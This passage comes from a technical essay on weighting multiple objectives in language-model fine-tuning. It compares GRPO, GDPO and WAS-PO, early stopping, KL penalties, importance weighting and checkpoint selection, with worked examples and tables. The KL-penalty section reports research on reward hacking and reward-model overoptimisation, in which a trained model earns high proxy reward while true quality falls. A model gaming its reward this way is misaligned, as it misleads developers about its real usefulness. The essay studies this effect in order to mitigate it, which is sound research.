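GDPO does not settle conflicts between the rewards. In the made-up group of four answers in the first section, each of the three rewards went to half of the answers, so their spreads are equal. GDPO therefore gives exactly the same advantages as GRPO and still makes the wrong answer B more probable. GDPO also doesn't help with a group of three in which two answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but at equal weights the two normalised rewards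 are negatives of each other and cancel.

The weights mean different things under the two methods. If a designer wants one point of clarity to be worth one point of accuracy, summing the raw rewards keeps that exchange rate within each prompt, but GDPO changes it. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect replaces each weight wₖ with wₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of reward k across the answers to a given prompt. In a group of 16 answers, a yes-or-no reward has a standard deviation of 0.25 if one answer earns it and 0.52 if eight do, so if two such rewards start with equal weights, GDPO gives the rarer one about twice the weight of the other.

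For rewards on a continuous scale, the change can be much larger. Olaleye and colleagues used a length reward that varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that passed a basic check. When all the answers in a group passed, GDPO stretched these small differences to the same spread as any other reward, so part of the update may go to differences that nobody cares about.

### Dropping the standard deviation

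Some developers leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and only subtract the average. As the table with two answers shows, this does distinguish a total of 2 from a total of 1. Liu and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the model called the right tools with the right arguments. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. The results on a standard tool-calling benchmark are averages of five runs:

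| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, accuracy rose almost as much as under GRPO, but the model lost even the little formatting ability it had at the start. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A more specific reason may be that the rewards have different ranges. When half of the answers in a group have the right format and all are equally correct, the raw advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. When half get the highest correctness reward and half get the lowest, they are +3 and −3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages in both groups the same size. Without it, the advantages in the format group are only a sixth as large as those in the correctness group.

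*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), which analyses a single right-or-wrong reward, similarly describes the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt. Smaller steps would explain slow learning of the format, but not fully why the model learned none of it in 100 training steps.

GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO also depends on the rewards. When Olaleye and colleagues trained the same model on tool calling with their own rewards, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on new prompts only with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397). GRPO was slightly more accurate with two rewards (0.479 against 0.474) and with four (0.519 against 0.516). Their accuracy and format rewards both ran from 0 to 1, so with two rewards there was probably little imbalance for GDPO to correct.

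### Easy and hard objectives

Rewards with equal spreads do not produce equal progress, because some objectives are easier to learn. Liu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on competition mathematics with two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. In the runs with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO. Correctness dipped during those steps and then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps under GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest answers grew longer.

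The models did not fully recover the accuracy they lost on the hardest problems. Under both methods, all three models finished training with lower accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition for school students, than they started with. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and to 56.9% with GDPO. Accuracy rose on some easier tests. On the AMC competition, for example, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with GDPO.

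The obvious response is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues did so with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned length reward, which an answer earns only if it is both short enough and correct. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and went over the limit in 85.6% of its answers. The results afterwards were:

| Method | Length weight | Accuracy, plain reward | Over the limit, plain reward | Accuracy, conditioned reward | Over the limit, conditioned reward |
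|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GRPO | 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 38.3% |
| GRPO | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 56.5% | 43.8% |
| GRPO | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| GDPO | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| GDPO | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| GDPO | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the weight had almost no effect on length. The share of over-long answers clearly rose only at 0.25, and even then stayed below 5%. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about a point at each step, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of that size may be noise.

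Liu and colleagues explain the weak response by the difference in difficulty. The normalisation probably contributes. Suppose that all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, so that only their lengths differ. GRPO multiplies the length reward by its weight w and then divides by a standard deviation that contains the same w:

A = w(r − r̄) / (wσ) = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is the answer's length reward and r̄ the group's average. The weight cancels, and a length weight of 0.01 produces the same update as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight at this stage, but nothing in such a group opposes the length reward, so even a small weight pushes towards shorter answers. A reward that almost every answer can earn will end near its maximum under any weight that pushes steadily in one direction.

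The conditioned reward removes this push, since a group of wrong answers gets no reward for being short. It also ranks a long correct answer above a short wrong one. At equal weights, the plain rewards give both answers one point. With the condition, the wrong answer scores 0 and the correct one still scores 1.

At equal weights under GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the level before training, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight also had more effect with the condition in place. Under GRPO, the share of over-long answers rose with each reduction in the weight, but under GDPO nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, so the weight still did not work as a smooth control.

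Pan and colleagues used the same kind of condition for their slides, setting the whole reward to 0 if a slide failed to display. A condition suits cases where one objective has clear priority, because the second objective earns no credit until the first reaches a set level. Other methods keep the sum but adjust the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), for example, multiplies each weight by a factor based on how saturated its reward is.

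Adding an objective can also weaken the ones already in the sum. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs, first with rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, then with a third for code that runs without errors. On one set of contest problems, adding the third reward under GRPO cut the share of programs with errors from 14.1% to 3.9%, but the share of over-long answers rose from 14.2% to 19.3%, although the weight on length had not changed. Under GDPO, the share of over-long answers rose less, from 14.3% to 15.8%. On another of the four test sets, however, over-long answers became rarer under both methods.

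### Correlated rewards

If a designer includes two nearly identical measures of brevity, each with a weight of 0.3, they act together like one brevity reward with a weight of 0.6. Partial overlap has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.5, both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.6. By the covariance formula in the previous section, their covariances with the weighted total are 1.3 for accuracy and 1.1 for format. Accuracy has twice the weight of format, but the total correlates almost as strongly with format as with accuracy.

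In GRPO, correlation also affects the size of the update. Positive correlations increase the standard deviation of the total reward, and dividing by it shrinks the advantages. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this leaves the relative weights of the raw rewards unchanged. It also shows that a reward on a large scale can almost entirely determine the divisor. In one of its examples, a single reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total.

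Whether positive correlation between rewards distorts the weights depends on what the weights are meant to apply to. Olaleye and colleagues note that weights meant for the raw rewards need no correction. But if a weight of 0.3 on length should apply only to the part of length that is separate from accuracy, a plain sum gives length too much influence. For this case they built WAS-PO, which whitens the normalised rewards (transforms them so that they no longer correlate) and then adds them with the chosen weights.

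The correction can reverse an objective. To separate two overlapping rewards, whitening subtracts some of each from the other, and it subtracts more as the correlation grows. For weights a and b, with a greater than b, the weight that finally acts on the lighter reward is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

This is negative exactly when

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight turns negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this happens above 0.80, and with equal weights it never happens. At a correlation of 0.98, weights of 1 and 0.3 become effective weights of 2.94 and −2.01, so training lowers the second reward.

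Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. An answer earned the format reward only if it was correct, and nearly every correct answer had the right format at first, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. Under WAS-PO, correct answers without the format received the largest advantages. The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The correlation had dropped below the threshold, to about 0.41, by step 50, but the algorithm kept lowering the format reward because it used a slow-moving average of past correlations.

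This failure comes from the correction, not from ordinary weighted sums. With positive weights and a positive correlation, each reward covaries positively with the plain sum, so to first order neither reward falls. GDPO, which adds the normalised rewards without whitening them, raised both rewards to 0.86 in the same experiment.

The correction also had no clear benefit elsewhere. In tool calling with three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher weighted reward in training than GDPO, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better, and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower. Olaleye and colleagues suggest merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or leaving them unwhitened. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless the method keeps its final weight from becoming negative.

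## How training time changes what the weights do

Most training runs stop before the weighted sum has converged. Stopping early can prevent most of the decline that a full run would cause in an objective, but it can also leave the objective at the worst value it would reach in a full run.

### Two pairs of losses that start out alike

Both outcomes appear in small examples under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so at a step size of 0.01, time 2.6 means 260 steps. Each example weights L₁ by 0.9 and L₂ by 0.1, and starts where L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is zero.

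The conflicting pair is the one-parameter example used earlier to show where a weighted sum comes to rest:

L₁ = (x − 1)²/2 and L₂ = x²/2

Gradient flow moves x at the rate 0.9 − x. Starting from x = 0, this gives

x = 0.9(1 − e^(−t))

The compatible pair has a second parameter, y, which only L₂ uses:

L₁ = (x − 1)²/2 and L₂ = (x + y)²/2

Both losses are zero at x = 1 and y = −1, so one model can satisfy both objectives completely. Starting from x = y = 0, gradient flow follows

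dx/dt = −0.9(x − 1) − 0.1(x + y)

dy/dt = −0.1(x + y)

The solution combines two exponentials. Their rates, 1.011 and 0.089, are the eigenvalues of the weighted sum's matrix of second derivatives:

1 − x = 0.880 e^(−1.011t) + 0.120 e^(−0.089t)

x + y = 0.976 (e^(−0.089t) − e^(−1.011t))

L₁ is half the square of the first quantity and L₂ is half the square of the second.

| Time | Compatible: L₁ | L₂ | Total | Conflicting: L₁ | L₂ | Total |
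|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| 2.6 | 0.013 | 0.248 | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.347 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.400 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |

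In the compatible pair, the total has fallen by 92% at time 2.6, but L₂ is almost exactly at its peak. L₁ has pulled x most of the way to 1, and y has barely begun to follow. Further training repairs the damage, so a developer who stops at time 2.6 makes a temporary drift permanent. (Correctness in the GDPO runs, which dipped and then partly recovered, followed a similar course.)

In the conflicting pair, L₂ rises throughout training. By time 0.5, L₁ has made 59% of its possible improvement, while L₂ has risen by about 15% of its eventual increase. L₂ rises slowly at first because it grows with the square of the distance moved.

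The two pairs therefore call for opposite decisions, yet their curves are almost the same up to time 1, and nobody could tell them apart with the noise of a real run. Training on each objective alone wouldn't distinguish the pairs either, because each loss can reach zero alone in both pairs. The angle between the gradients is also a poor guide. In the compatible pair it is 135 degrees throughout the run, a strong conflict, even though the objectives share an optimum. The clearest difference appears late, when the compatible pair's total keeps falling slowly towards zero while the other pair's levels off at 0.045. The compatible total loses 92% of its starting value by time 2.6, but losing the remaining 8% takes more than ten times as long.

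In the conflicting pair, stopping early has the same effect as changing the weights. A full run ends at x = w₁, so stopping at time t gives the same model as a full run with a first weight of 0.9(1 − e^(−t)). At time 0.5 that weight is 0.35, so a developer who set the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 gets the model that a full run with 0.35 and 0.65 would produce. In the compatible pair, no positive weights reproduce the early-stopped model, because a full run with any of them ends with both losses at zero.

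### What training learns first

The compatible pair follows a general rule. Near a minimum, a weighted sum is roughly quadratic, and parameter space can be split into directions along which gradient flow moves independently. If the weighted sum has curvature s along one of these directions, the remaining distance to the minimum along it shrinks as e^(−st), so training covers 63% of that distance by time 1/s.

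In the compatible pair, the steep direction is almost the same as x, and training covers 63% of the distance along it by time 1. The shallow direction is almost the same as y, and training takes until time 11 to make the same progress. When only L₂ has curvature along a direction, the weighted sum's curvature there is L₂'s curvature multiplied by its weight, so reducing the weight tenfold makes training along that direction take ten times as long. Training is therefore slow to learn what only a lightly weighted objective requires, unless that objective's curvature is large enough to make up for the weight.

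With equal weights, L₂ peaks at 0.038 and recovers about twice as fast as with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it peaks at 0.447 and takes until about time 270 to return to 0.002.

Efroni, Kretzu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Multi Objective Optimization*, studied objectives that share an optimum. For such objectives the weights determine how fast training gets there, and the endpoint stays the same. One of their examples has two losses:

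f₁ = (1 − Δ)x₁² + Δx₂² and f₂ = Δx₁² + (1 − Δ)x₂²

With Δ = 0.01, f₁ is steep in x₁ and nearly flat in x₂, and f₂ is the reverse. Training on f₁ alone moves x₂ towards the optimum at a rate of 0.02. With equal weights, both parameters approach it at a rate of 1, which is 50 times as fast for x₂.

Equal weights aren't always the best choice, though. In another of their examples, all but one of the objectives can be curved only along the first parameter, while the last is curved along every parameter. With ten such objectives, training along the other parameters is ten times slower with equal weights than with all the weight on the last objective. The fastest weights depend on the shapes of the losses, so they may not match anyone's view of which objectives matter most.

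Efroni and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, CAMOO, which at every step picks the weights that maximize the lowest curvature of the weighted sum. For the compatible pair, it would pick 0.6 and 0.4. Training with these weights is fastest in the long run, though only slightly faster than with equal weights, and it causes more temporary drift, with L₂ peaking at 0.061 instead of 0.038.

The speed guarantee requires at least one weighting that gives the combined objective positive curvature in every direction. *Simple Optimizers for Convex Aligned Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) shows that if one direction is flat under every weighting, the rule can return arbitrary objective weights. Large neural networks probably have many such directions, so the rule would need changes before it could set objective weights for training them.

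The times in these examples don't transfer to real training runs either. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the step for each parameter and would move y much sooner. But in a real network, the directions that improve an objective rarely line up with single parameters, so Adam probably removes only part of the delay.

### Early stopping as a hidden objective

A run that stops early comes close to minimising the weighted sum plus a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters, rather than the weighted sum alone.

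Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made this precise for linear models with squared error. They compared gradient flow with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the size of the parameters. Their runs start at zero, so size and distance from the start are the same thing. For a start θ₀, ridge regression minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|²

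Along a direction of curvature s, ridge regression with penalty λ covers the fraction s/(s + λ) of the distance to the optimum, and gradient flow run for time t covers 1 − e^(−st). If λ = 1/t, both fractions are close to st when st is small and close to 1 when it is large. They differ most at intermediate values. At st = 1, for example, ridge regression covers 0.50 of the distance and gradient flow covers 0.63.

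Ali and colleagues prove that with this match, the risk of gradient flow (the expected squared error in estimating the true coefficients from noisy data) is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22, and gradient flow's lowest risk was 1.004 times ridge regression's.

The two solutions can differ despite the bound on risk. For the compatible pair at time 2.6, ridge regression with λ = 1/2.6 gives x = 0.66 and y = −0.14, while gradient flow gives x = 0.84 and y = −0.14. Ridge regression shrinks x more than gradient flow, which has mostly learned it by then.

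Ali and colleagues also derive the penalty that reproduces gradient flow exactly. In the same units as λ, its strength along a direction of curvature s is

s / (e^(st) − 1)

For the compatible pair at time 2.6, the penalty is 0.08 along the steep direction and 0.34 along the shallow one. The weighted sum's curvature is about 13 times the penalty in the steep direction but about a quarter of it in the shallow direction. The hidden objective therefore hardly slows progress on L₁, but it outweighs L₂ in the shallow direction, where the weights need to move to reduce L₂.

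Staying near the start can therefore help or hurt L₂, depending on the pair. In the conflicting pair it keeps L₂ low, because L₂ is lowest at the start. In the compatible pair, the pull towards the start has little effect on x but still holds y back, and this mismatch makes L₂ high.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning begins from a trained network, and three papers from 2026 extend the argument to that case. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, put the penalty in explicitly. For squared error and a network that is smooth around its starting parameters, they prove that

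|θₜ − θ₀| ≤ C (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the parameters. Without a penalty the bound is Ct, which grows for as long as training continues. With a penalty it never exceeds C/λ, the value that the unpenalised bound reaches at time 1/λ. This is the same match between time and penalty as in the linear case, although here it links two upper bounds and not the distances themselves.

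Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, ask why two to five passes through the data are usually enough. They treat a stopped run as roughly a ridge regression on the change from the pretrained model. In their analysis, a pretrained model that is already close to the target limits the useful number of steps, and an error term grows as training continues. (They set λ equal to the step size times the number of steps, the inverse of Ali and colleagues' match. The inverse makes more sense, because a longer run is free to move further.)

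The theory covers very wide networks on a single regression task, and nobody can compute its optimal stopping time in practice. But Sun and Raskutti's experiments with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open language model, suggest why tasks in a mix might need different amounts of training. They measured how quickly the eigenvalues of each task's kernel matrix, which play the role of the curvatures above, fall from largest to smallest. Among three classification tasks, the eigenvalues fell fastest for product reviews, where the model came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 examples. They fell slowest for a test of logical entailment, where the model learned slowest and did worst. The experiment varied the number of examples rather than the length of training, so it supports the idea only indirectly.

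In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026), Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion found a different hidden objective. Their model multiplies two layers of parameters together, and its task depends on only a few of many features. If the two layers start almost balanced, the hidden objective penalizes adding a new feature but not keeping one from pretraining, even if that feature's size changes a lot, as long as its sign stays the same. With enough data and strong enough signals, training corrects wrong signs and finds the missing relevant features before it adds any new irrelevant ones. Further training then fits the noise, so it helps to stop after the relevant features are learned and before that happens.

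If language models behave similarly, the pull towards the starting point would mainly hold back objectives that need new features. An objective that reuses features from pretraining could change the model a lot with little resistance.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement fine-tuning often includes staying close to the starting model as an explicit objective. Developers subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. They usually add this penalty to guard against errors in a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The objective at risk is then the true quality of the answers, which has no term of its own in the weighted sum.

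Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that risk by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then trained language models on the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, following

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time, and the curve also describes how quality changes during a run.

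Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty simply made the score level off sooner. They compared the effect to early stopping and warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Later work found that the two are not interchangeable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on three kinds of reward, with and without a KL penalty. The first three rows give the share of answers that a judge model preferred to reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school mathematics:

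| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

All the runs with a reward model used early stopping, so the penalty's advantage in those runs probably doesn't come only from stopping training early. Some of it may come from tuning, since Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength and the runs without a penalty had no such setting. When a rule checked the answer instead, the penalty made the smaller model clearly worse and hardly changed the larger one. A correct rule leaves less for the penalty to prevent, but the penalty still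 limits how much the model can learn.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the reference, so that the penalty measured the distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original one. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1B model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no strength of the ordinary penalty matched. In theory, several resets and a weaker fixed penalty have the same best model, so the difference probably comes from the path that training takes. They suggest that resets lead to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. Distance from the original model therefore did not determine the model's quality here, although it did for Gao and colleagues.

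Developers are similarly split over whether to use a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular safeguard in training from human feedback as of 2026, but developers who use rule-based rewards often leave it out. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

Without a penalty, longer training can favour some questions over others even when there is only one reward. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs on competition mathematics, accuracy rose at every level of difficulty during the first 250 steps. By step 1,000, it had risen another 0.9 points on the easiest fifth of questions but fallen by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other four fifths. These changes are small, but they match the pattern of the conflicting pair, in which stopping earlier would have helped.

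How far a model can safely move depends on the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that K should grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by only about 2.3.

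A limit on distance from the starting model also can't correct a faulty reward, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the KL penalty kept true quality rising only while the model stayed close to where it started. A method that tracked where the reward model had training data worked at greater distances.

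Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does work.

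### When example weights fade

In the compatible pair, the weights matter during training but not at the end. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same in neural networks that can fit all their training data. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%.

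The usual classification loss explains much of this. Let m be the margin by which the network favours the correct label. For a large margin the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Once a network has fitted all its examples, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of this fading effect in terms of margins.

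Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights because the margins are still small when training ends. A penalty on large parameters restores some of the effect by limiting the margins. Byrd and Lipton found this awkward because the effect of a weight depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the margins and did not restore the effect.

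Removing examples had a more lasting effect than reducing their weight. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network still favoured the other class after long training, and weights meant to compensate did not correct this. This suggests that, for the earlier nine-to-one mix of mathematics and safety examples, very long training might remove the effect of the ninefold weight but not that of having so few different safety examples.

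The finding should carry over best to supervised fine-tuning on separate kinds of prompt, which one large model can fit all at once. But few developers train long enough for it to apply. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually stopped after three or four passes through the data, but under the more extreme weights BERT's predictions took over 100 passes to settle. So the weights still matter when fine-tuning normally ends. Training until their effect fades would mean fitting every training example, which risks overfitting.

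The finding does not carry over to objectives that truly conflict, for which longer training makes the weights matter more. In the conflicting pair, L₂ at time 2.6 is 0.24 higher with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 than with equal weights, and this gap grows to 0.28 by the end. In the compatible pair, the same gap shrinks from 0.21 at time 2.6 to 0.002 at time 30. Byrd and Lipton make a similar contrast with models too simple to fit their data, which must make some errors, so the weights determine which ones.

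Reinforcement fine-tuning with several rewards for the same answer is often closer to the conflicting pair. The model keeps sampling new answers, so it has no fixed set of examples to fit. In the earlier example with two possible answers, longer training only strengthened the effect of the weights.

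## How stopping rules and checkpoint selection pick among objectives

Developers rarely know in advance whether a declining objective will recover, so they use a rule to decide when to stop a run. Most of the common rules depend on one combined number, which an objective with a small weight barely affects.

### Stopping when the total levels off

The simplest rule ends training when the weighted sum changes by less than a fraction ε of its value L between two checks. If only objective i is still changing, the sum changes by wᵢ times as much. Objective i can therefore move by up to

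εL / wᵢ

between checks without keeping the run going. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and wᵢ = 0.01, that is 0.1. An objective with a weight of 0.9 can move by only about 0.001. The run may end while the light objective is improving quickly or while it is getting worse. If another objective moves the other way, the two changes cancel in the sum and the light one can move even further.

*Weighted Optimization*, a manual for software that fits several data sets at once, describes the same effect for a rule that stops fitting once the error falls below a set limit. If the limit is 1% and the largest weight is 1, the error on a data set with a weight of 0.5 only has to fall below 2%.

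A tighter tolerance doesn't reliably help. Take the compatible pair of losses from the previous section, with a step size of 0.01. If training stops when a step lowers the total loss by less than 0.1% of its starting value, the run ends after about 150 steps, with L₂ at 0.21. With a tolerance ten times smaller, it ends after about 440 steps, and L₂ is again 0.21 because it has peaked and fallen part of the way back.

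### Waiting for an improvement

Rules with "patience" end training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of consecutive checks, and keep the model with the best score. Any new best score restarts the count. Training therefore continues as long as gains on the heavily weighted objective raise the score faster than losses on the lightly weighted one lower it, however large those losses become. Once the heavily weighted objective levels off, an improvement in the lightly weighted one has to be large enough to stand out from the noise in the score.

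Suppose the score is 0.8 times the accuracy on one task plus 0.2 times the accuracy on another, and the first accuracy is 80% on a sample of 500 questions. Its standard error is 0.018, which adds noise of about 0.014 to the score. The second accuracy would have to rise by 0.07 to move the score by the same amount. The noise between checkpoints is smaller if they all answer the same questions, but the objective with the smaller weight is still at a disadvantage.

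Under this rule, the validation score determines both when the run ends and which checkpoint is kept. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses separately in *Don't stop me now*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, for 20,000 passes through the data, and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. After every pass, they recorded several validation measures and the test performance. They then worked out which checkpoint would be chosen using each measure over the whole run, and which would be chosen if the run also ended after 20 passes without improvement in that measure. They calculated the shortfall from each choice as the gap in test performance between the chosen checkpoint and the best one in the whole run, divided by the best one's performance.

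The table gives results for the tabular data when the training loss was cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the goal was a high macro-F1. Macro-F1 scores each class separately and then averages the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. C-Loss and PolyLoss are alternatives to cross-entropy. The figures are 95th percentiles, so they describe the bad cases and not the typical run:

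| Validation measure | Gap when it only picks the checkpoint | Gap when it also ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| PolyLoss | 0.312 | 0.337 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |

Macro-F1 was the best measure for choosing a checkpoint from a finished run but the worst for deciding when to stop training. It changes only when the network changes a predicted label, so it can probably stay flat for many passes while the loss keeps falling. A patience of 20 is also very short for a run of 20,000 passes, and a longer one would probably have narrowed the gap. In the image experiments with cross-entropy training, the gap was 0.021 with or without stopping on macro-F1. With C-Loss training, stopping on macro-F1 raised the gap from 0.037 to 0.972, which means the worst runs stopped when the network had learned almost nothing.

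These are classifiers with one task each, and Apicella and colleagues caution against applying the results to language models. But classes of different sizes resemble objectives with different weights, since cross-entropy and accuracy both count each class in proportion to its number of examples. Selecting checkpoints by cross-entropy instead of the target metric widened the gap only slightly when the target was accuracy (from 0.104 to 0.125), but nearly doubled it when the target was macro-F1 (from 0.171 to 0.312), perhaps because it selected checkpoints that did badly on rare classes.

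Apicella and colleagues propose, as future work, rules that use one measure to end the run and another to choose the checkpoint. This also seems sensible for several objectives, where one could use a smooth loss to decide when to stop and separate scores for each objective to decide which checkpoint to keep.

### Choosing among saved checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint after the run has finished avoids stopping too soon, but the checkpoints still have to be ranked, and the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose one checkpoint scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two objectives, and a later one scores 0.90 and 0.40. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the later checkpoint has the higher weighted score, 0.80 to 0.76. With equal weights, the earlier one does, 0.70 to 0.65. The later checkpoint ranks higher once the first weight exceeds two thirds.

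The weights used to select a checkpoint needn't match the ones used in training. A developer who trained with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 can recover some of the lost performance on the objective weighted 0.2 by scoring checkpoints with equal weights, if the run saved a checkpoint from before that objective got worse.

Developers can also set these weights by accident, through the number of benchmarks they average. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be helpful, write code and avoid toxic text. They reported the average of five benchmarks, two for helpfulness, two for code and one for toxicity, so toxicity had a weight of 0.2. On this average, a model made by averaging the parameters of three specialist models beat one trained on all the data together, 51.5 to 51.0. If the three aims are weighted equally, the parameter-averaged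 model narrowly loses, 59.0 to 59.1.

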